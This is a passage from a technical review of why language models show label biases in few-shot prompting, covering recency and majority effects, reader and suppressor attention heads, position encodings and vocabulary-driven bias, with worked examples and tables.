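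Guo and Yuan also measured how much of the collapse came from a constant push towards one label. For each prompt, they averaged the log-odds of the two labels over all the test inputs and subtracted that average from each input's log-odds. This restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 collapsed cases and accuracy in 36 of them. In most cases, the model could still tell the test inputs apart, but the constant push kept this from showing in its answers.

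We don't yet know whether label frequency itself biases diffusion models. The derivation doesn't depend on a causal mask, because the answer position can attend to every demonstration with or without one, so we should expect a frequency effect in both kinds of model. The closest evidence comes from prompts with an odd number of demonstrations, which had one extra positive label. When the labels alternated, some models of both kinds gave the positive answer less often with an odd number of demonstrations than with an even number, which is the opposite of majority label bias.

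This is probably weak evidence about the effect of frequency, because in an alternating prompt the extra label also changes which label comes last. When Guo and Yuan put all the positive demonstrations before all the negative ones, the last label was always negative, and the difference between odd and even numbers of demonstrations disappeared in the two diffusion models they tested this way. The models may be continuing the alternation, predicting positive after positive, negative, positive, negative. Liu found a similar effect in Pythia models, where strict alternation between "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled labels. Measuring the effect of frequency in a diffusion model would require varying the label counts and shuffling the demonstrations.

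## Why do later demonstrations often count for more?

The tipping-point formula depends only on the number of each label, not their order. It gives N N P P and P P N N the same attention shares, yet rearranging balanced demonstrations substantially changed the accuracy of GPT models. For attention to explain recency bias too, either the reader heads must copy late labels more strongly than early ones, or something earlier in the model must bias the comparison towards late labels.

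### Two routes for position

Yu and Ananiadou propose that both happen. To see the difference, split a reader head's attention logit for label position $j$ into two parts:

$$s_j = m_j + p_j$$

Here $m_j$ measures how well the query vector matches the demonstration's content, and $p_j$ depends only on the label's position. On the direct route, $p_j$ is higher for late labels, so the head gives them more attention regardless of what their demonstrations contain.

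The indirect route works through $m_j$. By the time the reader heads act, earlier layers have brought information from the whole prompt to the answer position. Yu and Ananiadou describe the vector there as a mixture of the test input, the nearby demonstrations and the distant ones. Suppose, for illustration, that their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and that the test input is praise. If the two praise demonstrations come last, 90% of the mixture comes from praise and 10% from complaints. If they come first, the split is 70% to 30%. The second mixture produces a query vector that matches the "foo" positions less well and the "bar" positions better, although the test input hasn't changed. Real vectors don't combine this neatly, but order can affect the match even in a head with no positional preference.

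The answer position does seem to hold information about the demonstrations. In word-pair experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a query vector taken from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations redirected attention. They didn't vary the order, though, and the indirect route needn't favour late demonstrations. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that relative position encodings shift influence towards nearby tokens, while the causal mask shifts it towards early ones as layers accumulate.

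### Moving the matching pair to the front

Yu and Ananiadou tested their proposal on the prompts with two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" ones, where "foo" is correct. They moved the "foo" pair to the front and kept every sentence with its label. (They call this the reverse order, although the order within each pair stays the same.) In both Llama-7B and GPT-J, the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" positions fell, and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" positions rose. The attention logits must have changed, because the prompt still had two labels of each kind and the arithmetic of the softmax can't explain the result, as it can in the experiment that removed a demonstration.

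Yu and Ananiadou then removed the positional contribution inside their twelve heads and recalculated the attention weights. Attention shifted from the near positions to the far ones, as expected from the direct route. But the two orders still produced different attention weights, a difference the researchers attribute to the earlier layers.

The experiment also included two orders that put one pair inside the other, making four in all. Removing the positional contribution reduced the standard deviation of the attention weights across the four orders by 40.1% in Llama-7B and 37.7% in GPT-J. The remaining spread, about three fifths, may overstate the indirect route's share, because the contributions of independent causes add up as variances, not as standard deviations. Measured by variance, the removal eliminated a little over 60% of the spread, so the positional contribution and the indirect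 route are both substantial by either measure.

Accuracy also varied widely across these four orders, with a standard deviation that averaged 31 percentage points in Llama-7B and 38 in GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou don't report which order did worst, so these figures don't show the direction of the effect.

It's also unclear exactly what they removed. Their explanation refers to a positional embedding that forms part of each layer's input, which fits models such as GPT-2. Llama-7B and GPT-J use rotary encoding instead, and the paper doesn't describe how it removed the effect of position. If they simply skipped the rotation, the heads ran in a way they weren't trained for, which could have disrupted matching by content as well.

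The evidence for the indirect route is weaker because it consists only of the effect that remained after removing positional influence. Some of that remainder could be positional influence that the removal missed. The keys could also contribute, because the move gives the "bar" positions two earlier demonstrations to attend to, which may change their keys even though their own sentences stay the same. Patching the query vector from one order into the other, while keeping the keys fixed, would show how much of the remainder comes from the answer position.

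### Heads that favour the last demonstration

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined individual attention heads in Llama-2 7B. They gave the model one positive and one negative film review as demonstrations, followed by 40 test inputs, half of them positive. For two heads in layer 16, they measured the attention from the answer position to the label words.

Zhou and colleagues selected head 29 because its output favoured one label almost regardless of the test input. The head gave much more attention to the last demonstration, whether the test input was positive or negative. With a fixed order, this could reflect a bias towards either a particular label word or the last position, so they reversed the two demonstrations. The head again attended mostly to the last one. It also contributed unequally to the label logits.

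Head 19 gave both demonstrations nearly equal attention on average, but usually more to the one whose label was correct for the test input. Predicting the label that got more of this head's attention classified 35 of the 40 test inputs correctly. Random guessing would do that well less than once in a million tries, so luck couldn't plausibly explain the result, even if head 19 was chosen as the best of the model's 1,024 heads.

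The two heads are in the same layer, so they read the same residual stream. Whatever the earlier layers had mixed into the answer position, it still held enough information about the test input for head 19 to find the matching label. Head 29's preference must therefore come from its own query and key matrices, which either respond to position directly or pick up some trace of recency that head 19's don't. We can't tell from two heads how many others behave like head 29, and Zhou and colleagues didn't report removing head 29 on its own to see whether the model stopped favouring the last label.

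Gao and Gao found a milder version of the same preference across the reader heads of Qwen3-4B. The readers' attention logits rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label position to the last, so when both labels match equally well, the last gets 1.65 to 2.34 times the attention of the first. A matching class adds only 0.2 to 0.4 nats in a typical reader, so position can easily outweigh content in a single head.

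### An example with four demonstrations

Suppose a head's attention logits rise by 0.85 nats over four demonstrations in equal steps. The position weights, $e^{p_j}$, are then:

| Label position | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position weight | 1 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 2.34 |

Suppose two demonstrations match the test input and two don't. Each matching demonstration has a bonus $L$ of 0.5, which multiplies its weight by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

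If the matching pair comes first, its total is (1 + 1.33) × 1.65 = 3.84 and the other pair's is 1.76 + 2.34 = 4.10, so the wrong label gets more attention. If the matching pair comes last, its total is (1.76 + 2.34) × 1.65 = 6.76 and the other pair's is 2.33, so the correct label gets much more attention. If these four positions receive all the head's attention, moving the matching pair from first to last raises the correct label's share from 48% to 74%, with the same demonstrations and test input.

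The correct label gets more attention than the wrong one in the other four arrangements. It would also get more with the matching pair first if $L$ were above 0.57. A strongly selective head would therefore attend more to the correct label in any order, while a weakly selective one would attend more to the wrong label when the matching pair comes first.

This four-demonstration example uses a gradient that Gao and Gao discuss for prompts with twelve. If the logits rise by the same amount per demonstration instead of over the whole prompt, four demonstrations would span only about 0.23 nats, and the correct label would lead in every order. But the argument doesn't depend on the prompt being short. If six matching demonstrations come before six others and the logits rise evenly by 0.85 nats, the later six have 1.6 times the positional weight of the earlier ones. The matching bonus must then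 exceed 0.46 nats to keep the correct label ahead, which is more than a typical reader's bonus. With a gradient of 0.5 nats, it must exceed 0.27 nats.

A gradient of this size is too small to explain why GPT-3 strongly favoured Negative after P P P N. For an uninformative test input, the weights in the table add up to 4.09 for Positive (1 + 1.33 + 1.76) and 2.34 for Negative. The last label outweighs the three before it only if the logits rise by more than about 1.8 nats from first to last. GPT-3 may have had a steeper gradient than Qwen3-4B, or something else may have contributed to its preference for Negative.

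### What rotary encoding implies about distance

Rotary encoding could favor later demonstrations by weakening attention between distant tokens, which was one of the original arguments for using it. It has this effect only under special conditions. The encoding splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. If a query pair and the matching key pair start out aligned, moving the tokens apart turns them out of alignment and lowers the attention logit, but if they start out misaligned, moving the tokens apart can align them and raise it.

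Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query vector and any distance, some key vector receives the most attention at exactly that distance. They also proved that for randomly drawn query and key vectors, the expected attention logit is zero at every distance. In Gemma 7B, the heads rely mostly on the slow pairs, the slowest of which barely rotate across a prompt of a few hundred tokens. Some heads use the fast pairs to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. *Chimera* (2026) likewise describes decay with distance as a property that the rotations have on average and that trained heads can bypass. Rotary encoding therefore allows a head to prefer recent labels, but training determines whether it does.

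A more specific result concerns the matching bonus. *CoPE* (2026) compares a key that resembles the query with a random key, on the assumption that the entries of the vectors are independent and equally variable. At a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, the expected advantage of the similar key is

$$2\sigma^2 \sum_i \cos(\Delta\,\theta_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries and $\theta_i$ is the rotation speed of pair $i$. The sum fluctuates but tends to fall as the distance grows. For a head with 64 pairs and the usual speeds, as in Llama-7B, the advantage at 15 tokens is about 63% of its value at distance zero, and at 60 tokens about 47%.

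If real heads behaved like this, $L$ would be smaller for early demonstrations, so the margin would depend on order. This alone wouldn't make the wrong label win, because an early matching demonstration would keep some of its bonus, while a late non-matching one would gain nothing from being close. Recency bias like that in the worked example requires a rise in $p_j$, which lifts late labels of both classes.

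Rotary encoding could produce that rise too. A reader head attends to label positions more than to ordinary words, so its query vector probably partly matches the keys of all labels, whatever their class. If this shared match also weakens with distance, every late label gains attention. Gao and Gao didn't test this explanation. *Chimera* split the attention logits of a Qwen3-4B head into one contribution for each rotation speed, and the contributions added up to the actual logit almost perfectly. The same calculation for reader heads would show which speeds produce the gradient.

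Recency also appears without rotary encoding. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a model trained on a counting task without any position encoding showed a relative positional bias by its third layer. The causal mask and the earlier layers must have supplied the information about position.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, compared two models with rotary encoding and two with learned position vectors. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer. In the early layers, the last two words had about 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with the 20% they would have if all ten counted equally. In the final layer, nearly all the importance fell on the last word. The pattern was almost identical on scrambled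 text, so it doesn't depend on grammar or meaning.

The increase with depth is less informative than it looks, because the model predicts from the last position alone. Any information that affects the prediction must therefore reach that position by the final layer, wherever it came from. The early layers give better evidence that recent words count for more. But in ordinary text, the latest words are often the most useful for predicting the next one, and the model may apply a pattern learned from such text to demonstrations.

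### From a preference in attention to a cause of bias

Gao and Gao's gradient and Zhou and colleagues' finding about head 29 both come from measuring attention. They show that heads attend more to late labels, which fits the direct route, but only an intervention can show that this extra attention makes the model favour the last label.

Changing how a model numbers positions can change both its attention and its predictions. When Chlon and colleagues renumbered positions in Qwen2.5-7B, the model became much less sensitive to the order of random symbols. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) reports that shrinking the distances used by rotary encoding increases attention to the middle of a long text. But both changes affect much more than the reader heads' attention to labels, so neither can separate the direct route from the indirect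 one.

Gao and Gao's evidence comes closer to few-shot classification. When they removed about two dozen suppressor heads, which normally counteract the latest label, Qwen3-4B favoured whichever label came last. This shows that the rest of the model is biased towards the last label. They attribute this bias to the readers' gradient, which has the right direction, but they didn't flatten the gradient to see whether the bias disappeared. Yu and Ananiadou's removal of the positional contribution comes closest to that test, but its effect on accuracy is relevant mainly to correcting the bias.

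A cleaner experiment would first remove the suppressor heads to expose the preference for the last label. It would then estimate $p_j$ for each reader head from many shuffled prompts and subtract it from the attention logits at the label positions, leaving $m_j$ in place. If the preference vanished, the direct route would be its cause. If it remained, the experiment would next keep the reader heads as they are and patch in query vectors from a prompt with the demonstrations in a different order.

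## Why does order sometimes have no effect, or favour early demonstrations?

The reader heads' bias toward late labels often doesn't show in a model's answers. Other heads can cancel it, and so can attention between the demonstrations. The causal mask also gives early text an advantage that grows with the number of layers.

### Heads that push against the latest label

Gao and Gao found 24 suppressor heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen3-4B. When other heads copy a label to the answer position, the suppressors lower that label's logit, most strongly for the label that came last. Earlier researchers had found similar heads in GPT-2 small, which counteract other heads that copy a name.

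Removing all 24 suppressors raised the margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), roughly tripling it. Removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. As with the readers, each head had little effect individually, at most 0.13 nats. Removing a similar group from Llama-3.2-3B raised the margin by 1.90 nats, although no single head in the upper layers changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats.

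Without its suppressors, Qwen favours whichever label came last. But the 1.39 nats don't measure how much recency bias the suppressors remove. Suppose the last label is correct in half of the prompts. If the suppressors only pushed against the last label, removing them would raise the margin in that half and lower it in the other, and the average would stay the same. Now suppose they also lower the correct label by $c$ nats, wherever it stands, and the last label by a further $r$ nats. Removing them then changes the margin by

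$$c + r \;\text{ if the last label is correct,} \qquad c - r \;\text{ if it is not}$$

The average is $c$, so 1.39 nats is the strength of the general suppression, and we can't infer $r$ from it. To find the recency effect, Gao and Gao checked how the margin varied with the position of the last matching demonstration, both with and without the suppressors.

The suppressors roughly balanced the readers' bias towards late labels with twelve demonstrations, but outweighed it with six, which biased the model against the latest label. SmolLM3-3B showed the same change between six and twelve demonstrations, and three heads accounted for most of its order effect. In a prompt like N N P P, a bias against the latest label makes the model favour Negative. This looks just like primacy bias, even though the early demonstrations have not become more influential.

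Suppression also tends to be stronger in larger models. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time in four Qwen3 models and added up the effects of those whose removal raised the margin. The total was 0.8 nats at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.2 at 1.7 billion, 3.8 at 4 billion and 3.3 at 8 billion. This might help explain why some larger models are less sensitive to order. But these are again average margins, so they don't measure how much of the suppression falls on the latest label.

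Gao and Gao suggest that the suppressors also determine which of two recent labels the model predicts when demonstrations conflict, the situation that Jiao, Wang and Hu examine in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026). The evidence for this is indirect, because Gao and Gao tested removing the suppressors only on prompts whose demonstrations agreed.

### Balanced on average, but not in every prompt

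Shuffling twelve demonstrations left Qwen's mean margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than a nat in half of the prompts. The average margin in these prompts was about 0.7 nats, so a change of that size can reverse an answer.

The stable mean does not rule out a recency bias. If the demonstrations start out in random order, the correct label comes last about half the time both before and after shuffling, so even a model that always adds a full nat to the label that comes last would keep the same mean margin. The comparison with the position of the last matching demonstration is better evidence of neutrality, because a recency bias would show up there.

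Gao and Gao attribute the changes in individual prompts to the readers' bias toward late labels. If the suppressors cancel that bias only on average, they must overcorrect in some prompts and undercorrect in others. Shuffling also changes the text that each label position can attend to, and therefore the keys that the readers compare with the test input. We don't know how much each effect contributes.

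Gao and Gao also tried to find out what determines the suppressors' strength. They expected that training on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen them, because recency bias lowers accuracy on such prompts. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B for 400 steps, one on prompts with many demonstrations and the other on prompts with few, using tasks that didn't appear in the test. Removing the suppressors then raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about the same as before training. But in both copies, removing the readers lowered the margin about three times as much as before training.

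The prediction failed, but the test could have missed a modest change because the intervals extend about half a nat in either direction. Suppression of the latest label could also have grown without changing the average margin. If the suppressors already balanced the readers in long prompts, training had little recency bias to correct.

### What happens when demonstrations attend to one another

The attention heads that gather information from the demonstrations can also become less biased towards late ones when the demonstrations attend to one another. In experiments on word-mapping tasks, Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another but let the answer position attend to all of them. These heads, called function-vector heads, then attended more to later demonstrations.

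Normal attention between the demonstrations reduced this bias, but only in longer prompts. With three demonstrations, it hardly changed how attention was distributed. With ten, it moved the average position in the prompt, weighted by attention, 0.4 to 0.6 places towards the start on nearly all the ordinary tasks.

If attention logits rise in equal steps over ten demonstrations, reducing the total rise by about 0.55 nats moves the centre half a place earlier. The logits of Qwen's readers rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats over a whole prompt, so a reduction of that size would remove most of a typical reader's preference for late labels. But the half-place shift comes from different heads, mainly in Gemma 2 2B rather than Qwen, so the comparison only shows that the effect is large enough to matter.

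Wang and colleagues also report that attention remained evenly spread across the demonstrations. They found normalised entropy above 0.95, on a scale where 1 means every demonstration gets the same attention and 0 means one gets all of it. Attention can still strongly favour recent demonstrations at this level of entropy. For example, if the attention logits rise in equal steps from the first of ten demonstrations to the last, the last can get 4.5 times the attention of the first with entropy of about 0.95.

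The first demonstration has no earlier one to attend to, so its keys are the same whether or not demonstrations can attend to one another. The cause must be either that later demonstrations' keys attract less attention once they contain information from earlier ones, or that the query vector at the answer position changes. Wang and colleagues measured where attention went, but not whether the model's answers became less dependent on order.

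Their experiment also shows why attention from the answer position doesn't fully measure a demonstration's influence. An early demonstration can affect the answer through a later one that attends to it, even if the answer position barely attends to the early one.

### Why depth favours early tokens

Wu and colleagues trace this indirect influence through a network with only attention layers. Each layer replaces the vector at a position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Multiplying the attention weights of successive layers gives each original token's share of the final mixture.

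Take three tokens, each of which attends equally to itself and to every earlier token. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third of each. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the second position now contains half of the first token, and the third position contains a third of it. The first token's share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{11}{18} \approx 61\%$$

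After three layers it is 79%. The causal mask prevents the first position from receiving anything from later positions, while those positions keep receiving more from the first.

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text, as long as the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds. A softmax never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes on a little more of the first token.

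Position encodings work against this. The simplest case is ALiBi, which lowers an attention logit by a fixed amount $m$ for each token of distance. After $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to cover the distance in one hop per layer, where a hop may have length zero. This count grows with distance and with the number of layers. The exponential penalises distance, and the product of the two is largest about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, that is 3 tokens back in a three-layer network and 48 in a 32-layer one. Adding layers therefore moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger distance penalty moves it towards the end. For rotary encoding, Wu and colleagues focus on the slowest rotations, where the penalty is much weaker.

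They also trained small attention-only networks on a task that resembles few-shot classification. Each input had eight labelled items followed by a test item. To measure position preference, they put the same item in two places with different labels, then compared accuracy when the earlier label was correct with accuracy when the later label was correct. Deeper networks favoured the earlier label more, whichever position encoding they used. ALiBi and rotary encoding reduced this preference.

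When the matching item was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with a position encoding learned to do better when it was at either end than when it was in the middle. A trained model's preference for some positions may therefore come from its training data as well as its architecture.

### What the residual stream changes

If large language models behaved like these attention-only networks, the first token would dominate everything after dozens of layers. It doesn't, as Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out. Their explanation is that a real transformer adds each attention output to the residual stream instead of replacing what was there. They represent a layer as a mixture of the two:

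$$R = (1-\lambda)\, I + \lambda A$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights, $I$ leaves every vector unchanged, and $\lambda$ is the share that comes from attention. When $\lambda$ is low, each position keeps more of its own information, so recent tokens have more influence on the last position.

We can add this to the example with three tokens. These are the shares of the third token's final vector, with $\lambda = 0.2$ in the last row:

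| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three attention layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Three layers with a residual stream | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The last token now has the most influence and the middle one the least. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that any fixed $\lambda$ above zero still leads to the same collapse onto the first token at infinite depth. The residual stream slows the collapse, and real models have too few layers to complete it.

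They tested the theory on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated $\lambda$ for each layer from the sizes of the vectors, predicted how much each token should influence the next-word prediction, and compared this with the measured influence. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.62 when the theory included only attention, and 0.09 when it also included the residual stream. A distance of 1 would mean that all the influence was at the wrong end of the text. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. Changing the strength of the attention outputs shifted influence in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

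This is good evidence about tokens in ordinary text, but it doesn't measure how much each demonstration's label influences the prediction. The first token of a prompt is usually an attention sink and part of the first input rather than its label, so its influence needn't favour that label. In Zhao and colleagues' fact-retrieval test, for example, GPT-3 repeated late answers too often, with hardly any sign of a U-shape. One could test the theory on demonstrations by changing the label at one position at a time and measuring the effect on the margin.

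### When the model already expects an answer

Order also matters less when the model already gives the correct output a high probability without demonstrations. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) uses this probability as its measure of prior knowledge. Recency effects were 43% stronger when prior knowledge was low, across eight kinds of task ranging from arbitrary letter-to-number pairs to capital cities, each tested with 24 demonstration orders. The rank correlation between prior knowledge and recency was −0.49 (reported p = 0.033). With only eight data points, this correlation can't give a p-value that low, so either the analysis used more than eight points or the p-value is wrong.

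A strong expectation can hide an order effect without reducing it, because accuracy changes only when the margin changes sign. A one-nat increase corrects the answer if the margin starts at −0.5, but leaves accuracy unchanged if it starts at 2.5. Gao and Gao's prompts with ordinary labels had an average margin of 5.4 nats in Qwen, so a one-nat change would rarely affect accuracy there. We'd need to compare margins to find out whether prior knowledge weakens recency bias itself.

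Kim also argues that recency bias explains most of a model's wrong outputs, and attributes to it eight of the 11 errors that OPT-1.3B made on 24 test inputs. But Kim counted an error as recency if the model repeated the output of any wrong demonstration, including the first. The eight cases therefore show that the model copied from the wrong demonstration, not that it preferred the last one. None of the 11 errors matched the answer the model would have given without demonstrations, which suggests that prior knowledge didn't simply override the prompt. Kim's account of how prior knowledge affects success is inconsistent, though. One part of the paper reports success rates of 83.3% for high prior knowledge and 41.7% for low, and another part reverses them.

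Some of what a model learns from demonstrations seems to depend very little on order. In a patching experiment with Llama-2-7B, Kim tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations that paired people with sports. The model's probability for outputs of the right kind averaged 98.4% and never fell below 90.7%. But recognising that the answer should be a sport is easier than choosing the right sport, so order could still affect that choice.

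### Moving the whole block

An advantage for early demonstrations can also mean that the whole set works better near the start of the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved them as a block between four positions: the start and end of the system prompt (the general instructions before a conversation), and the start and end of the user's message. In the last position, the demonstrations came after the test input.

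Across ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Cobbina and Zhou found that early placement usually gave the best accuracy, and they describe this as a primacy bias. Their results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU support a narrower conclusion:

| Place of the demonstrations | Average accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
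| Start of the user's message | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message | 45.2% |

On this task, the three places for demonstrations before the test input didn't differ significantly from one another, but all three were significantly better than the place after it. One possible reason is the causal mask, which prevents the test input's tokens from attending to demonstrations that come after them.

Other tasks showed larger differences, and the best place for the demonstrations varied with the model. Small models tended to do best with them in the system prompt, while Llama3 70B did best on several tasks with them at the start of the user's message, closer to the test input.

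None of this shows whether the first or last label in the block has more influence, because the order within the block never changed. A model could have a strong recency bias among demonstrations and still do best with the whole block at the start. Moving the block also changes what text separates the demonstrations from the test input, and whether the demonstrations are in the instructions or the user's message.

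### Why many demonstrations can make order matter less

In classification, order may also matter less because a prompt has many demonstrations. Chung and colleagues found that accuracy on such prompts varied little across random orders. A random order tends to spread both labels over the whole prompt, which explains this result without suppressor heads.

Suppose a reader's attention logits rise by 0.85 nats from the first label position to the last, in equal steps, and each label appears equally often. We can average the positional part of the logits for each label and see how far apart the two averages are:

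| Number of demonstrations | Typical gap in a random order | Gap when all of one label come first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 nats | 0.57 nats |
| 12 | 0.16 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 100 | 0.05 nats | 0.43 nats |

The typical gap is the standard deviation over random orders. With a hundred shuffled demonstrations, neither label gets much of an advantage from its positions. But sorting the demonstrations by label creates an advantage that hardly shrinks as the prompt gets longer. An experiment that tries only a few random orders would almost certainly miss this effect.

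The calculation assumes that the total rise stays the same in longer prompts, and Gao and Gao measured order effects only up to twelve demonstrations. If most of the rise came at the last few positions instead, the final labels could keep a large advantage even in a shuffled prompt. The argument also assumes that demonstrations are interchangeable apart from their labels. That is reasonable for film reviews but not for worked mathematical solutions, where Chung and colleagues found that order mattered more as they added demonstrations.

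## Which causes lie outside attention to the labels?

A model can be biased towards one label even if it copies labels from the demonstrations without bias. Suppose a prompt has two positive and two negative demonstrations, in an order that gives neither label an advantage. For each review, the reader heads find the matching demonstrations and add 0.5 nats to the correct label's margin. But the model also scores the word "Positive" 0.75 nats higher than "Negative", whatever the review. Positive reviews then get a margin of 1.25 nats and negative ones −0.25, so the model labels every review "Positive".

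A preference like this can be mistaken for majority label bias. If we test only prompts with three positive demonstrations and one negative, an excess of "Positive" answers could come from the label counts or from the preference for the word, so we have to test the opposite imbalance too. Say the model leans towards "Positive" by 1.25 nats when three of the four demonstrations are positive and by 0.25 nats when three are negative. Half the difference, 0.5 nats, is then the effect of the counts, and half the sum, 0.75 nats, is the preference for the word.

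### Preferences for certain words

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours label words that are common in its training data, a tendency they call common token bias. On DBPedia, where all 14 topics are equally frequent, the model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When it had no demonstrations, the correlation between how often it gave each topic and how common the topic's name is in general text was 0.67, so word frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation. Frequency is a likely cause, but this result doesn't establish it, because there are only 14 topics and some are probably easier to recognise than others.

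In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) distinguish three label biases. Vanilla label bias is a preference for a label word that exists without context. Context-label bias comes from the prompt and includes majority label bias and recency bias. Domain-label bias, which they identified, comes from the vocabulary of the texts to be classified.

To measure domain-label bias, they replaced the test input with random words. Random English words gave GPT-J no preference between the labels "hate" and "neutral". Random words from a dataset of tweets used for detecting hate speech gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although the two classes in the dataset are nearly balanced. That is a lean of about 2.9 nats. Their measure compares the two sets of probabilities:

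$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|P(y \mid \text{English words}) - P(y \mid \text{dataset words})\big|$$

If each label got exactly 50% with the English words, the tweets would score 0.45. A score of 0 means the dataset's vocabulary makes no difference.

Fei and colleagues explain the effect with the example of a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Medical vocabulary occurs mostly in texts about people with health problems, so the model is biased towards "sick" for every patient. That vocabulary is decent evidence of illness in general text, but much weaker evidence among medical descriptions, where it occurs in both classes.

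The words of the test input can reach the answer position only through attention, so domain-label bias does depend on attention, but not on attention to the labels. More demonstrations didn't remove it either. On three tweet datasets with a large domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight:

| Number of demonstrations | GPT-J | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
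| 0 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| 16 | 53.7 | 48.0 |

Larger GPT-3 models didn't do consistently better on such tasks. Replacing the labels with "X" and "Y" seems to remove the bias, since correcting for the dataset's vocabulary then made little difference. But once Fei and colleagues had corrected for the bias, GPT-J did best on the hate-speech tweets with the meaningful labels, so the associations that bias the model also help it recognise the classes.

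The bias was similar in size across five GPT models but varied a lot between datasets. It was largest in tasks such as detecting hate speech, and small for film reviews like those in SST-2. Much of the evidence on label frequency and order comes from SST-2, so that evidence probably understates how much a dataset's vocabulary can matter.

### Where a preference for a word could be stored

An MLP can favour a word without reading anything from the demonstrations. Its second matrix consists of fixed vectors $v_i$, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

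$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

The coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input $x$, but the vectors don't. Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix gives the amount it adds to the logit of each word in the vocabulary.

Zhou and colleagues selected the MLP vectors in Llama-2 7B for which a label word was among the ten highest-scoring words, and added up the logits for each label without giving the model any input. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model answered "positive" more often on SST-2 without demonstrations. Both gaps were larger with the labels "good" and "bad". With "satisfied" and "disappointed", the total was higher for "disappointed", and the model gave that answer more often.

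This match is suggestive, but it covers only three pairs of words, and the calculation leaves out the coefficients. A vector that strongly promotes "positive" has little effect if its coefficient is always close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues' second method does include the coefficients. It looks for MLP vectors that add to the label logits, favour one label over the others, and have nearly the same coefficient for every test input. The same criteria, applied to a head's output, identify biased attention heads. They removed each kind of component separately, using prompts with one demonstration per label. Here are the accuracies on two of the datasets and the average over all 12:

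| | SST-2 | TREC (question types) | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 87.2% | 72.9% | 67.1% |
| Without the biased MLP vectors | 94.2% | 73.0% | 68.4% |
| Without the biased heads | 94.2% | 80.7% | 69.7% |
| Without either | 94.5% | 80.8% | 70.5% |

Removing the heads helped more on average than removing the MLP vectors, which helped mainly on film reviews. So attention heads can also have a nearly constant preference for a label, and we can't assume that MLPs supply the label prior and attention supplies the evidence from the demonstrations.

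On SST-2, removing either kind of component alone gave almost the whole improvement. We would expect this if the error is a constant bias toward one label, because removing any component that pushes toward that label reduces the bias. Zhou and colleagues also set their selection thresholds to make the average label logits as balanced as possible on a small set of examples. The removed vectors clearly contributed to the bias, but the improvement doesn't show that they were its main source.

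Liu's patching results do not rule out a role for MLPs. With eight "cat" demonstrations, patching an MLP's output recovered only 6.0% of the lost probability of "dog" in layer 7 of Pythia-1B and −0.4% in layer 11. But patching would also show no effect for an MLP that pushed the prediction strongly towards "cat", if it did so equally in the skewed and the balanced prompt.

### Separating the demonstrations from the meaning of the words

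A constant preference for a word is different from knowledge of what the word means. The first favours "animal" for every sentence, while the second favours it only for sentences about animals. Gao and Gao's comparison of ordinary and exchanged labels, described earlier, measures the effect of meaning. The margin is $R + P$ with ordinary labels and $R - P$ with exchanged ones, where $R$ is the effect of the demonstrations and $P$ the effect of meaning. These are the results for four Qwen3 models, with twelve demonstrations per prompt. All figures but the last column are in nats:

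| Model size | Ordinary labels | Exchanged labels | Demonstrations ($R$) | Meaning ($P$) | $P/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
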